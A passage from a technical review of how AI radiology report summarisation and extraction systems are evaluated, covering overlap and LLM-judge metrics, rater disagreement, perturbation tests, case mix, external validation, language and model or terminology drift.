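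A model's instructions can also put it at a disadvantage in a ROUGE comparison. Bhattacharya, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Abstractive Summarization Models for Clinical Radiology Reports*, tested several models on 500 chest X-ray reports. BART, a small model they had fine-tuned on such reports, had the highest ROUGE-L score, 0.33, against 0.23 for ChatGPT-4. But they had told ChatGPT-4 to write one sentence and leave out anything speculative or ambiguous, while the radiologists' Impressions in their examples contain phrases like "infection is not excluded". In one of those examples, BART mentioned only streaky opacities that suggested partial lung collapse, and left out the congested blood vessels and possible infection that were in the original Impression.

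### Comparing meanings, labels and entities

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends partly on the words around it. The program finds the most similar reference word for every word in the output, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities. "Enlarged heart" can therefore count as a partial match for "cardiomegaly". But "left" and "right" also occur in similar contexts, as do "mild" and "severe", so mixing them up lowers the score only slightly.

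BERTScores also cluster near the top of the scale, so readers who don't know this can mistake a poor score for a good one. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' comparison, the best models averaged 0.88. The worst, an older type of network whose output in one example degenerated into repeating "cardiopulmonary vascular", averaged 0.81.

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), who work for the radiology AI developer Harrison.ai, chose cases in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* to argue for their own scoring method. The cases concern text written from images, but the measures work the same way on summaries. In one, the reference described worn discs, a slightly slipped vertebra and narrowed nerve openings in an elderly patient's neck. Google's MedGemma-27B answered "Cervical spondylosis", meaning wear of the neck vertebrae, which the clinician judged acceptable. The answer scored 0 on ROUGE-L and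 0.819 on BERTScore. On a different case, the same model replied that it could not tell from the image, and that reply got the same two scores.

These examples are slightly weaker evidence against the measures than Mall and colleagues suggest. For two of the images, they print one acceptable and one unacceptable report, and every conventional measure in their table scored the acceptable one higher, though sometimes by only 0.01. The examples do undermine any fixed pass mark, because equal scores on different cases can mean quite different things. "Cervical spondylosis" may not deserve full marks either, since a surgeon might well want to know about the slipped vertebra.

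CheXbert is a BERT-type classifier that reads a chest X-ray report and marks each of 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The score measures how well the labels of the two reports match, regardless of wording. This should catch the missing "No" in the example above, but a pneumothorax on the wrong side gets full credit, and anything outside the 14 labels doesn't count. Researchers also have to decide how to score uncertain labels. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) treated them as not positive, so "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" would score the same, even though many Impressions exist largely to convey that difference.

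RadGraph F1 is more detailed. A model extracts anatomical terms and observations from each report, tags every observation as present, absent or uncertain, and records which body part it belongs to. The score measures how much the results from the two reports overlap. If the extraction works, the score can detect a wrong side as well as a missing "No", but the terms still have to match, so "Cervical spondylosis" scored 0 on this measure too.

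### Using an LLM to find the errors

More recent measures use an LLM to make the comparison. In GREEN, a model counts the clinically significant errors in a report in six categories. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and added weights of 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for a non-urgent finding that changes management, 0.25 for a minor finding, and 0 for an expected sign of ageing.

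CRIMSON's developers tested it and the older measures in three ways. The first was RadJudge, a set of 30 purpose-built cases in which three chest radiologists had agreed on how to rank the candidate reports. The second used 50 chest X-ray reports, each with four alternative versions in which six radiologists had counted the significant errors. The third used about 100 pairs of reports that three radiologists had rated, and CRIMSON's scores matched the radiologists' preferences best. The table covers the first two tests, and for the second it gives the lowest and highest correlation across the four sets of alternatives. The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the measure and the radiologists always put two reports in the same order and 0 if they agree on the order as often as they disagree.

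| Measure | RadJudge cases passed, of 30 | Correlation with radiologists' error counts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 2 | 0.54–0.67 |
| BERTScore | 6 | 0.46–0.58 |
| CheXbert | 8 | 0.18–0.46 |
| RadGraph F1 | 5 | 0.41–0.64 |
| GREEN | 10 | 0.62–0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 30 | 0.61–0.71 |

ROUGE-L failed nearly all the purpose-built cases but ranked the other reports better than CheXbert did, and on one of the four sets it did as well as CRIMSON. CRIMSON's perfect score on RadJudge is weak evidence in its favour, because its developers wrote the cases, partly to illustrate its design principles. The correlations are more informative, and suggest that word overlap is acceptable for comparing large numbers of reports but bad for deciding whether a particular report is safe.

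CRIMSON did much worse when other researchers tested it. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested several LLM-based measures on two other collections, one of chest X-rays and one covering nine types of imaging. With GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, CRIMSON's correlations with the radiologists fell to between 0.20 and 0.30. CRIMSON's developers had used a different model, which may explain part of the drop. The paper's own method, which asks the model for an overall score along with its error counts, reached 0.33 to 0.37 on the chest X-rays and 0.43 to 0.45 on the mixed collection.

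The ranking of the measures depended on how the radiologists had judged the reports. In the chest X-ray collection they had counted errors, and the plain total of GREEN's error counts correlated with theirs at 0.51 to 0.56, better than any overall score did. In the mixed collection they had given each report a mark from 0 to 5, and the same total correlated with those marks at only 0.19 to 0.25. A figure for agreement with radiologists therefore means little without knowing what the radiologists were asked to judge.

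LLM judges also have trouble detecting omissions. When Bologna and colleagues planted one to three errors in each report, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted the omissions whenever there was more than one. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. With the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's correlation on the mixed collection fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high.

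An error count is easier to trust if someone can see which errors went into it. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, broke the comparison into steps that leave such a record:

1. An LLM splits each report into single findings, including normal ones, and grades each from routine to critical. The grade depends on the reason for the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor ordered the scan to look for one.
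2. The LLM pairs findings that concern the same structure and abnormality, however the reports word them. "Moderate pulmonary edema" pairs with "no pulmonary edema", so the contradiction counts as one error instead of an omission plus an unsupported statement.
3. Fixed rules and the LLM compare each pair on ten attributes, such as side, size and certainty. The main score is the number of significant errors.

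To test it, the team took 100 CT reports and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three altered versions of each, with up to seven planted errors. Two radiologists compared every version with the original without knowing what the model had changed. Across 600 readings they logged 1,582 errors and judged only 29% of them clinically significant, although the team had intended every planted error to be significant. A measure that weights all errors equally would therefore mostly count errors that radiologists consider clinically insignificant.

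The radiologists agreed much better on how many errors a report contained (a tau of 0.69) than on how many were significant (0.40). Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.40 means that two radiologists put about 70% of pairs of reports in the same order. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the LLM, the tau between RadMatch's count of significant errors and the radiologists' counts was 0.45. This can fairly be called as good as the agreement between experts, though that agreement was not very strong.

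Radiologists then checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies, most of them with real model outputs. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted but downgraded 25 of the 100 it had called significant. The three steps did not improve the score much. When the same LLM was asked for the number of significant errors in a single request, its counts agreed with radiologists about as well, at 0.42 on the CT reports. RadMatch's advantage is that a researcher can look up each error and overrule it.

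### Whether the original report is a good reference

All these measures treat the original radiologist's text as correct. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each study and flagged critical errors in both the original and the AI-generated reports. They often flagged different errors. At least two reviewers agreed on a correction in 14.6% of original reports and 20.0% of generated ones. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction* sensibly had its two radiologists grade the original findings by the same rubric as the generated reports.

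A measure that scores a generated report against the original can never show that the generated one is better. *RadRef* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no reference report. Two radiologists had marked the errors in the original report and a generated one for each of 100 chest X-rays. The measure agreed with them about which report was better in 63% of studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is a modest result, but the correlation between the two radiologists on omissions was only 0.39.

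A generated Impression can also be scored against the Findings, which may give a different result from scoring it against the radiologist's Impression. If it mentions a small cyst that the radiologist described in the Findings but left out of the Impression, the cyst will count as correct against the Findings but unsupported against the radiologist's Impression. Neither comparison can determine whether the cyst belongs in the Impression, because that is a matter of emphasis.

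One way around these problems is to have clinicians read the summaries. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale in *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o* (August 2025). They had trained their own model, LLM-RadSum, on 956,219 CT and MRI reports from one hospital. Its median F1 score, which works like ROUGE-L, was 0.75 on other reports from that hospital and 0.44 on reports from four other hospitals. The F1 score cannot distinguish worse summaries from differences in how those hospitals phrase things.

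Three senior radiologists and two clinicians then assessed the output of both models on 1,800 reports. LLM-RadSum did better than GPT-4o on both the F1 score and the human ratings. Its median F1 was 0.58, against 0.30 for GPT-4o. More than 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's outputs met the raters' standards for factual consistency, coherence, medical safety and clinical use, while at least 27.8% of GPT-4o's needed changes. According to AuntMinnie's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?*, the raters found 88.9% of LLM-RadSum's impressions completely consistent with the report, and 43.1% of GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that an overlap score can show which of two very different systems is better. But LLM-RadSum's F1 of 0.58 looks mediocre even though the raters accepted most of its outputs, so the score was a poor measure of its quality.

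### Ten clinicians and 200 cancer scans

Disagreements about what makes a good Impression can go unnoticed even with a large panel of raters. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, published in April 2026, reveals them by separating different kinds of rater. Staff of Rad AI, which sells software for drafting impressions, wrote it with clinicians at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. One of the systems they tested was Rad AI's own.

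The study used 200 CT reports on cancer patients, 50 from each of four abdominal radiologists. Each report had three Impressions. The radiologist wrote the first. Rad AI's model, fine-tuned on two to five years of that radiologist's reports, wrote the second. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the third from a detailed prompt with no example reports. Both models received the Findings and the scanning protocol, along with the reason for the scan, which many tests leave out.

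Ten clinicians rated the Impressions without being told where they came from. The four radiologists judged their own 50 cases, at least six months after the last of the scans. Three other radiologists and three oncologists each judged 80 cases. All of them also picked a favourite for each case. The paper reports only the differences between the shares of votes, but these are enough to work out the votes themselves:

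| Raters | Radiologist's original | Rad AI's custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists (200 votes) | 105 | 87 | 8 |
| Independent radiologists (240 votes) | 102 | 105 | 33 |
| Oncologists (240 votes) | 73 | 86 | 81 |

Radiologists in both groups strongly preferred the human and customised Impressions to GPT-4.1's. The oncologists, who act on these reports, had no significant preference.

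Mistakes do not explain the radiologists' dislike of GPT-4.1. On a scale from 1 to 3, the original radiologists gave its Impressions 2.87 for correctness and their own 2.85, and they rated GPT-4.1's as slightly more complete. For conciseness, they gave GPT-4.1 only 1.30 and themselves 2.75. GPT-4.1's Impressions averaged 75 words in six items, while the radiologists' averaged 41 words in three. The oncologists found the longer version a little clearer but no more useful. All the groups rated the risk of harm as low for all three sources.

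The result favours customised drafting, but there are reasons for caution besides the vendor's involvement. The custom model had learned from each radiologist's old reports, while GPT-4.1 had seen none, so the comparison partly tests whether radiologists prefer Impressions written in their own style. Giving GPT-4.1 a few examples or a strict word limit might have closed much of the gap. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since an Impression twice the usual length is easy to recognise. Still, the independent radiologists had no particular reason to prefer their colleagues' style, and they rated the custom model's Impressions as highly as the human ones.

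The paper also cites an earlier example of this difference between the professions, a 2024 test of GPT-4 on chest X-rays. Referring physicians found GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful than those written by radiologists, while radiologists rated them worse on every measure. A developer who recruits only radiologists as raters will therefore tend to get a model that suits radiologists.

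### Why raters disagree

The raters in the April 2026 study often disagreed with members of their own profession. Two raters scored 40 cases in each independent group, and the study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like AC1 and kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the independent radiologists, alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, 0.30 for completeness and 0.03 for correctness. Among the oncologists, it was −0.09 for clinical utility.

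The paper concludes that there is no single right Impression. On this reading, low agreement reflects legitimate differences in judgement and taste, and a benchmark that averages the raters' marks hides these important differences. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (2024) supports this view, reporting that radiologists changed about six words on average, in 12 seconds, even when a subspecialist colleague had written the Impression.

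Correctness shouldn't be a matter of taste, since the Findings either mention a liver lesion or they don't. The rating scale may simply have been too coarse to pick up the differences. The average marks for correctness were between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3, so most Impressions got full marks. Suppose two raters each give full marks to 88% of Impressions and the middle mark to the rest, entirely at random. They will agree 79% of the time, but alpha will still be about 0. A value of 0.03 therefore means that when one radiologist found fault with an Impression, the other was hardly more likely than usual to find fault with it too. They could still have agreed about most Impressions.

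The number of points on the scale cannot be the whole problem, because the same radiologists agreed fairly well on conciseness using the same three points. The Impressions did differ in conciseness, so the raters had real differences to agree on. The study also deliberately gave the raters no training or calibration, to capture their everyday opinions. That is reasonable for a study of preferences, but it makes the correctness ratings hard to interpret.

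Clinicians also differ in strictness. In the Chinese test, three clinicians used a five-point scale to rate generated impressions, including on whether they could replace the originals. Their average marks for the best ultrasound impressions were 2.97, 3.82 and 4.56. The strictest clinician would not have accepted these impressions and the most lenient nearly would have, but all three mostly agreed on which prompts worked better.

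Corbière and colleagues' experiment suggests that each explanation holds for a different part of the judgement. When the radiologists had to log every error and the line where it occurred, they agreed fairly well on the number of errors but still disagreed about which were significant. Better instructions can probably settle most disputes about what an Impression gets wrong, but they are less likely to settle disputes about what it should have emphasised.

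On average, the oncologists had no favourite source, but they may well have cared which Impression was best for a particular patient. Pairs of oncologists who read the same case chose the same favourite more often than chance would predict, with an alpha of 0.29. For the independent radiologists, who did have clear preferences as a group, alpha was 0.03. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 40 shared cases.

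### Changing the report to see whether the summary follows

Some of these problems disappear if researchers change a report in a known way and check whether the summary reflects the change. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, changed words in the Impressions of CT and MRI reports, such as "mild" to "severe", or deleted whole items. They had six LLMs summarise the original and altered versions in plain language for patients. If "mild" was changed to "severe" in the report, the summary should also say "severe", so nobody has to write an ideal summary first.

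In a test on 300 reports, GPT-5-mini did best overall. When items were deleted from the reports, its summaries fully reflected the change in 87% to 90% of cases, depending on the prompt. When words were replaced, only 39% to 40% of its summaries reflected all the changes, and another 42% to 43% reflected some. It missed 8% of changes to the disease, but 24% of changes to the anatomy, 22% of changes to the degree of certainty and 21% of changes to descriptive words such as "substantial". Changes involving the word "suspicious" were lost in 24 of 46 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar pattern.

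These failure rates probably overstate the danger. Some altered reports contained up to 16 replacements, and some replacements made little medical sense, so a model may have dropped or corrected them. A summary for patients can also reasonably leave out a word like "adjacent". The researchers also automated the count of missed changes. GPT-5 listed the differences between the two summaries, and a program searched that list for the replaced terms, so a change that GPT-5 overlooked or worded differently could count as a miss. The pattern across types of word is more convincing than the exact percentages. It also matches a weakness of the overlap measures, since losing the word "suspicious" barely affects a ROUGE score.

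Even with planted changes, the evaluation still needed some human judgement. Two trainee radiologists marked 105 of the summaries for accuracy, certainty, sensitivity to the changes and unsupported statements. Their overall agreement with each other, measured by macro F1, was 0.53, slightly lower than GPT-5's agreement with each of them (0.55 and 0.56). The trainees agreed least on whether a summary contained an unsupported statement, perhaps because the term covers such different things. Of 100 such statements that the team sorted by type, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report had not made, two were invented diseases and none was invented anatomy. An added recommendation is by definition an error in a summary for patients, but in an Impression it might be what the referring doctor needs, since the American College of Radiology wants radiologists to suggest further tests where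 appropriate.

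## Whether the test reports resemble the clinic's reports

A test score predicts how well a system will do in a clinic only if the clinic's reports are similar to the test reports. That similarity is the third premise. The two sets can differ in their mix of cases, the institution that wrote them, language and date. Correcting for a different mix of cases takes little more than arithmetic. The other differences can change how well the system handles each report, and measuring the effect usually requires a new test.

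### The mix of cases

Suppose a classifier sorts breast reports into suspicious and unsuspicious, and correctly labels 95% of the unsuspicious ones and 75% of the suspicious ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it is 85% accurate. A screening service then runs it on 10,000 reports, of which 200 are suspicious. It correctly labels 9,310 of the 9,800 unsuspicious reports and 150 of the suspicious ones, so its accuracy rises to 94.6%. But it misses 50 suspicious reports, and only 150 of the 640 reports it flags are suspicious.

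| | Test set, 50% suspicious | Screening service, 2% suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 94.6% |
| Suspicious reports caught | 75% | 75% |
| Alarms that are right | 94% | 23% |
| Accuracy of a system that never raises an alarm | 50% | 98% |

The classifier reads each kind of report exactly as well in both columns. If p is the share of reports that are suspicious, then:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

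positive predictive value = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

A hospital that knows its own p can therefore work out what to expect, provided the researchers published sensitivity and specificity separately. Researchers have good reason to fill a test set with suspicious reports, because a random sample of 500 from this screening service would contain only about ten, and one extra miss would lower the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. Rong and colleagues had a similar reason to include equal numbers of every CAD-RADS category. But it is a mistake to expect the overall accuracy from such a test in the clinic.

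The formulas assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. Suspicious reports from a cancer centre may describe large, obvious tumours, while those from a screening service describe small changes in cautious language.

Real systems show the same effect. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) tested software that reads X-ray images at four centres in two countries. The share of patients with a lung nodule or mass ranged from 4% to 19% across centres, and the share of nodule alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 69%. Sensitivity and specificity also varied, but if they had been 70% and 88% at every centre, the difference in prevalence alone would have moved the share of correct alarms from about 20% to 57%. The exact observed range is unreliable because two centres had only 12 and 8 patients with nodules.

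A real classifier has come close to the system that never raises an alarm. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, trained a small image classifier to detect 14 chest findings. At the default threshold, it never reported 11 of them in 12,000 test images. Its Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities and is better when lower, was 0.045, which looks excellent. But a predictor that ignored the image and always gave each finding's average frequency would have scored 0.047. They had trained the classifier only briefly and on low-resolution images, so its failure does not show how better systems would perform. They advise printing the score of a do-nothing system beside every result, which would help readers of any test with few abnormal cases.

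Normal cases are also often easier. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025; Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026) compared 24 models on 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 US sites. The models wrote the Findings section from the images. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 made no significant error in 92% of normal studies but in only 42% of abnormal ones. For MedVersa, the best model on abnormal studies, the figures were 89% and 43%.

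With those rates, MAIRA-2 would score 87% in a clinic where nine in ten X-rays are normal and 52% in a hospital where two in ten are. The gap is probably narrower for systems that start from text, since a radiologist has already found the abnormalities, but it is unlikely to vanish because normal reports are short and much alike.

### Another hospital's wording

Radiologists pick up phrases, templates and abbreviations from their departments, and a system trained on one department's reports may come to depend on them. BI-RADS BERT, for instance, was trained on reports from a single Toronto hospital. Researchers use external validation to find out whether this matters, but for a long time few did. In *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies*, Davidson, Poon and colleagues (2021) assessed the same 164 studies from 2015 to 2019 as Casey and colleagues, and counted external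 validation in 15 of 139 (10.8%), slightly more than Casey and colleagues had. All of this work predates today's LLMs.

Where researchers did test on outside reports, performance usually fell. *A scoping review of large language model based approaches for information extraction* (Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke, 2024) covered 34 studies, seven of which had external validation. In the five that gave F1 scores for both their own and outside reports, the falls ranged from less than one point to 35, with a median of five. A system for extracting TI-RADS, the thyroid equivalent of BI-RADS, dropped from 98 to 85. The largest fall, from 74 to 39, was for a system built on an Indian hospital's reports and tested on reports from a US database. Despite the review's title, all 34 studies used BERT-type or older models, so these figures are weak evidence of how a prompted GPT or Gemini would perform.

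*Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later meta-analysis of 28 studies, found no significant difference in performance between the eight with external validation and the 20 without. This seems to conflict with the 2024 review, but the meta-analysis compares different systems doing different tasks, and a team with a strong system may be more willing to test it elsewhere. The pairs in the 2024 review are better evidence on this question because each compares the same system at two hospitals, although there are only five pairs.

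There is less evidence on summarisation, and the fall in LLM-RadSum's overlap score at outside hospitals is hard to interpret. *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on one institution's reports and then tested on CheXpert Plus, a public collection from another institution. A radiologist reviewed ten of the CheXpert Plus results and rated three positive, five neutral and two negative. Two negative ratings out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

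#### Why a public collection can hide the problem

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 227,835 chest X-ray studies from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It has official training and test sets. A model trained on the training set has never seen the test reports, so the test can detect simple memorisation. But the same department wrote both sets. If its radiologists nearly always use one stock sentence for a normal X-ray, a model can score well by learning that sentence, even if it fails on another hospital's wording. In *ReXrank* (2024), the leaderboard behind the later competition, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore judged MIMIC-CXR a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar data and added the private collection from 67 sites.

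In the review by Reichenpfader and colleagues, seven of the 34 studies used the MIMIC family of databases, and five of those seven also started from a version of BERT pre-trained on MIMIC text. That text may have included the test reports, though without their labels.

The competition results include two versions of CvT2DistilGPT2, a small model that writes reports from images. The versions have the same design, but one was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, and the other on IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana. On RadGraph F1, each version did better on its own collection, by 0.149 to 0.103 on the Boston reports and by 0.265 to 0.209 on the Indiana ones. On FineRadScore, for which GPT-4o rates the worst correction each report needs, the Boston-trained version did better on both collections. Some of the Indiana-trained version's RadGraph F1 advantage on the Indiana reports therefore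 probably came from matching the expected terms rather than from making fewer serious mistakes.

Performance also varied among the sites in the private collection. MedVersa came first at several sites but between 17th and 20th at three others. These swings in rank are less serious than they look because the models' scores were close. The top 19 models all fell between 0.450 and 0.475 on the score used for the competition's overall ranking, so a small change at one site could move a model many places.

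### Another language

Of the studies Davidson and colleagues reviewed, 86% used English reports. *MOSAIC* (Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model carries over to other languages. The researchers used MedGemma-4B, a small version of Google's open medical model, to find abnormalities mentioned in chest X-ray reports. They tried it with a plain prompt, with three example reports from the collection they were testing, and after fine-tuning it on English reports from MIMIC-CXR. The scores are F1, out of 100, for findings the report mentions as present.

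| Test reports | Plain prompt | Three local examples | Fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (English) | 55 | 59 | 88 |
| PadChest (English translation) | 61 | 77 | 74 |
| PadChest (Spanish original) | 53 | 72 | 71 |
| CASIA (French) | 69 | 82 | 82 |
| DanskCXR (Danish) | 62 | 65 | 58 |

Fine-tuning on several hundred reports from Boston raised the score by 33 points on reports from the same collection but lowered it by four points on the Danish reports. For all four sets of reports from elsewhere, including three local examples in the prompt worked at least as well as this fine-tuning.

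The 30-point gap between Boston and Denmark combines the effect of language with the effects of different institutions and a different list of findings. The PadChest rows isolate language better because they compare the same reports in Spanish and English. On these reports, the fine-tuned model scored only three points lower in Spanish than in English. The loss from language alone may well be larger in Danish, because Spanish is much more common than Danish in the text that models learn from.

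Differences in labelling can also be mistaken for differences in language. The Danish collection labels findings that a report explicitly rules out, such as "no pneumothorax". The model's F1 for these negative findings was 34 after training on MIMIC-CXR and fell to 13 after further training on the Spanish and French collections. Those collections label only findings that are present, so the extra training probably taught the model to disregard negative statements.

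Adding local reports to the training data recovered most of the lost performance. When Schiavone and colleagues added 1,600 Danish reports to the English, Spanish and French collections, the Danish score rose from 66 to 82. Just 80 labelled Danish reports were nearly as effective as the full Danish set when combined with machine translations of them and earlier training on the other languages. A weighted version of the score reached 82, compared with 86 for the full set. But the small model's score on MIMIC-CXR fell from 87 to 76 when it learned from all five sets together. A vendor that retrains one small model for each new customer could therefore make it perform worse for existing customers.

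### A later date

#### New words for the same findings

A classifier can become out of date without anyone changing it. The 2025 edition of BI-RADS, the first in twelve years, left the definitions of categories 0 to 5 alone but changed many of the terms that radiologists use to justify them. According to Kaplan and Aydemir, the main changes include these:

- "Lobulated" is now a shape for masses in mammography, ultrasound and MRI, while "microlobulated" has gone from the list of mammography margins.
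- "Milk of calcium", a harmless type of calcification, is now "layering", and "punctate" calcifications now count as "round".
- "Developing asymmetry" is no longer a separate term, although a new or growing asymmetry is still suspicious.
- Ultrasound has gained "non-mass lesion" and "echogenic rind", a bright halo around some invasive cancers.

A program that only extracts a stated category should be almost unaffected, since "BI-RADS 4A" looks the same as before. A program that infers the category is more affected. Kaplan and Aydemir describe a 12 mm mass with a wavy outline. Under the 2013 edition, a radiologist would call it oval with a microlobulated margin, which was a suspicious feature, so the category would probably be 4A. Under the new edition, the shape is lobulated, and the margin is either circumscribed or indistinct.

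A classifier trained on older reports has learned to associate "microlobulated" with a biopsy and "circumscribed" with a harmless lump. If a new report instead describes the mass as "lobulated" and "circumscribed", a reassuring word has replaced the warning sign, and the classifier may assign too low a category. Kaplan and Aydemir expect the new terms to alter some assignments modestly, so the correct category may also have changed. Researchers would then have to check their old reference labels as well as the model.

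The new edition also lets radiologists separate the category from the recommended action when a patient's circumstances call for it. Inferring category 4 or 5 from "biopsy recommended" worked well on older reports, but this change makes it less reliable.

How much accuracy a classifier loses will depend on how quickly its users adopt the new terms, and many departments will probably mix old and new for years. Researchers are also slow to catch up. In a January 2026 paper, Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues still called the 2013 edition the most recent. Developers can update a hand-written rule in minutes or add the new definitions to an LLM's prompt, but a BERT-type classifier needs newly labelled reports, which take longer to produce.

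#### A different model under the same name

Many hospitals would use an LLM that runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace or adjust the model without changing its public name. The hospital's validation results then come from a model it no longer uses, even though its reports and prompt haven't changed. A new version that is more accurate overall may still cause trouble. It might write "category 4, low suspicion" where the hospital's software expects "4A", or respond differently to a prompt that staff had adjusted to suit the old version.

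Model names are unreliable even in research. For example, the *ReXrank* leaderboard lists the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o as "GPT4V".

Newer versions tend to be better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 LLMs between November 2025 and April 2026 on seven tasks with Chinese reports. Among the 24 with publicly available weights, the average overall score rose from 0.45 for models released up to July 2025 to 0.59 for those released in April 2026. But at one task, inferring a BI-RADS category from the findings of several types of ultrasound, a version of Qwen3 from July 2025 beat every open model from 2026 except Kimi-K2.6. An update that improves a model overall could therefore make it worse at the task a hospital uses it for.

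A hospital may find it hard to tell an update to a model from random variation in its answers. Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026), in *Large language models in radiology exams*, gave four hosted models the same 100 multiple-choice questions twice, one week apart. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was highly consistent (kappa 0.87), while ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4 were only moderately consistent. Lee and colleagues found that models often gave different answers on repeated runs, so these results aren't evidence that the vendors changed anything that week. To detect an update, a hospital needs a fixed set of its own reports and a record of how often the answers normally vary. It can then rerun the set regularly and check whether the answers change more often than usual.

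Cheng and colleagues note that hospitals have little control over updates to proprietary models, and they recommend local validation and version control. A hospital can get that control by running an open model on its own computers, where the model changes only when staff change it. On the BI-RADS task with several types of ultrasound, open models were less accurate on average than proprietary ones (61% against 72%). But the best open model, Kimi-K2.6 (81%), nearly matched the best proprietary one, Claude Opus 4.7 (82%), so a hospital that chooses carefully need not lose much accuracy. It would not get automatic improvements, though, and its staff would have to update the model for the next edition of BI-RADS.

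### Whether general LLMs avoid the problem

Much of the evidence for falling scores comes from systems trained on one hospital's reports. A general LLM with a plain prompt has not been adapted to any hospital, so it has no advantage at one hospital that it could lose at another. Its training text is also so varied that unfamiliar synonyms should cause fewer errors. This is a good objection, and several recent results support it.

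*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, which used Qwen3 to look for errors within reports, such as a left-right mix-up or a conclusion that contradicted the findings. At the first hospital, 4.6% of 95,582 reports contained an error, and the test kept this natural proportion of faulty reports. Qwen3 caught 99% of them, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

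They then ran it on 44,839 reports from a second hospital. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.99 to 1.00 after rounding. Balanced accuracy, which gives rare errors as much weight as error-free reports, fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Balanced accuracy is the more informative measure, and 0.94 is still high for a model that had no training on either hospital's reports. The test was fairly easy, though, because both hospitals belong to the same Chinese medical university.

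*Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (2026) compares a large general model with two small medical ones at three sites. The first task was to identify reports of a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. Llama 3 70B was between 95% and 100% accurate at every site, while Meditron-7B ranged from 21% to 60% and BioMistral-7B from 38% to 78%. Llama's advantage may come more from its size than from being a general model, since it is ten times larger than the other two. It was less accurate, at 76% to 88%, on the harder task of deciding whether the procedure was complex.

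Size also helped in the *MOSAIC* tests. With three examples, MedGemma-27B scored 76 on the Danish reports, 11 points more than the 4B version. But a BERT-type classifier achieved the best result that Schiavone and colleagues cite for those reports, an F1 of 88. A large general model is therefore a better choice for a hospital with no labelled reports, but one with many may still do better with its own classifier.

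Prompts can also be too specific to one hospital's reporting style. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) tested prompts for generating Chinese liver MRI reports with Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Scores were notably lower on 1,009 reports from an outside centre. The best results there came from a prompt that included that centre's terminology and 25 of its reports as examples. Adapting a prompt this way is much less work than retraining a model, but someone still has to do it for each hospital.

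The breast ultrasound test by Cheng and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against relying on general LLMs to transfer between hospitals. All the models received the same plain prompts, with no examples from any hospital. On the task that combined several types of ultrasound, the 20 proprietary models averaged 84% and 87% at two hospitals and 44% at the third. The open models averaged 76%, 73% and 36% at the same hospitals.

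The third hospital's reports were not harder in general, since the models did slightly better there than at the other two when they had findings from only one type of ultrasound. Case mix may explain part of the drop, because one of the three hospitals specialises in cancer. The marking may explain more of it. The reference standard for biopsied lesions was the laboratory result, so the test partly measured how well a category predicted cancer, and the share of biopsied lesions may have differed between hospitals. The proprietary models' overall average of 72% is not close to their result at any of the three hospitals, and a fourth hospital would have to test its own reports to learn which of the three it resembled.

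## Why errors of equal number can differ in cost

A hospital can know how often a system will be wrong on the hospital's reports without knowing how much harm the errors will do. Accuracy counts each wrong category as one error, whether it leaves a woman's care unchanged or cancels her biopsy. The fourth premise is that the average score reflects harm anyway, but in several of the studies that checked, it did not.

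### Putting a cost on each error

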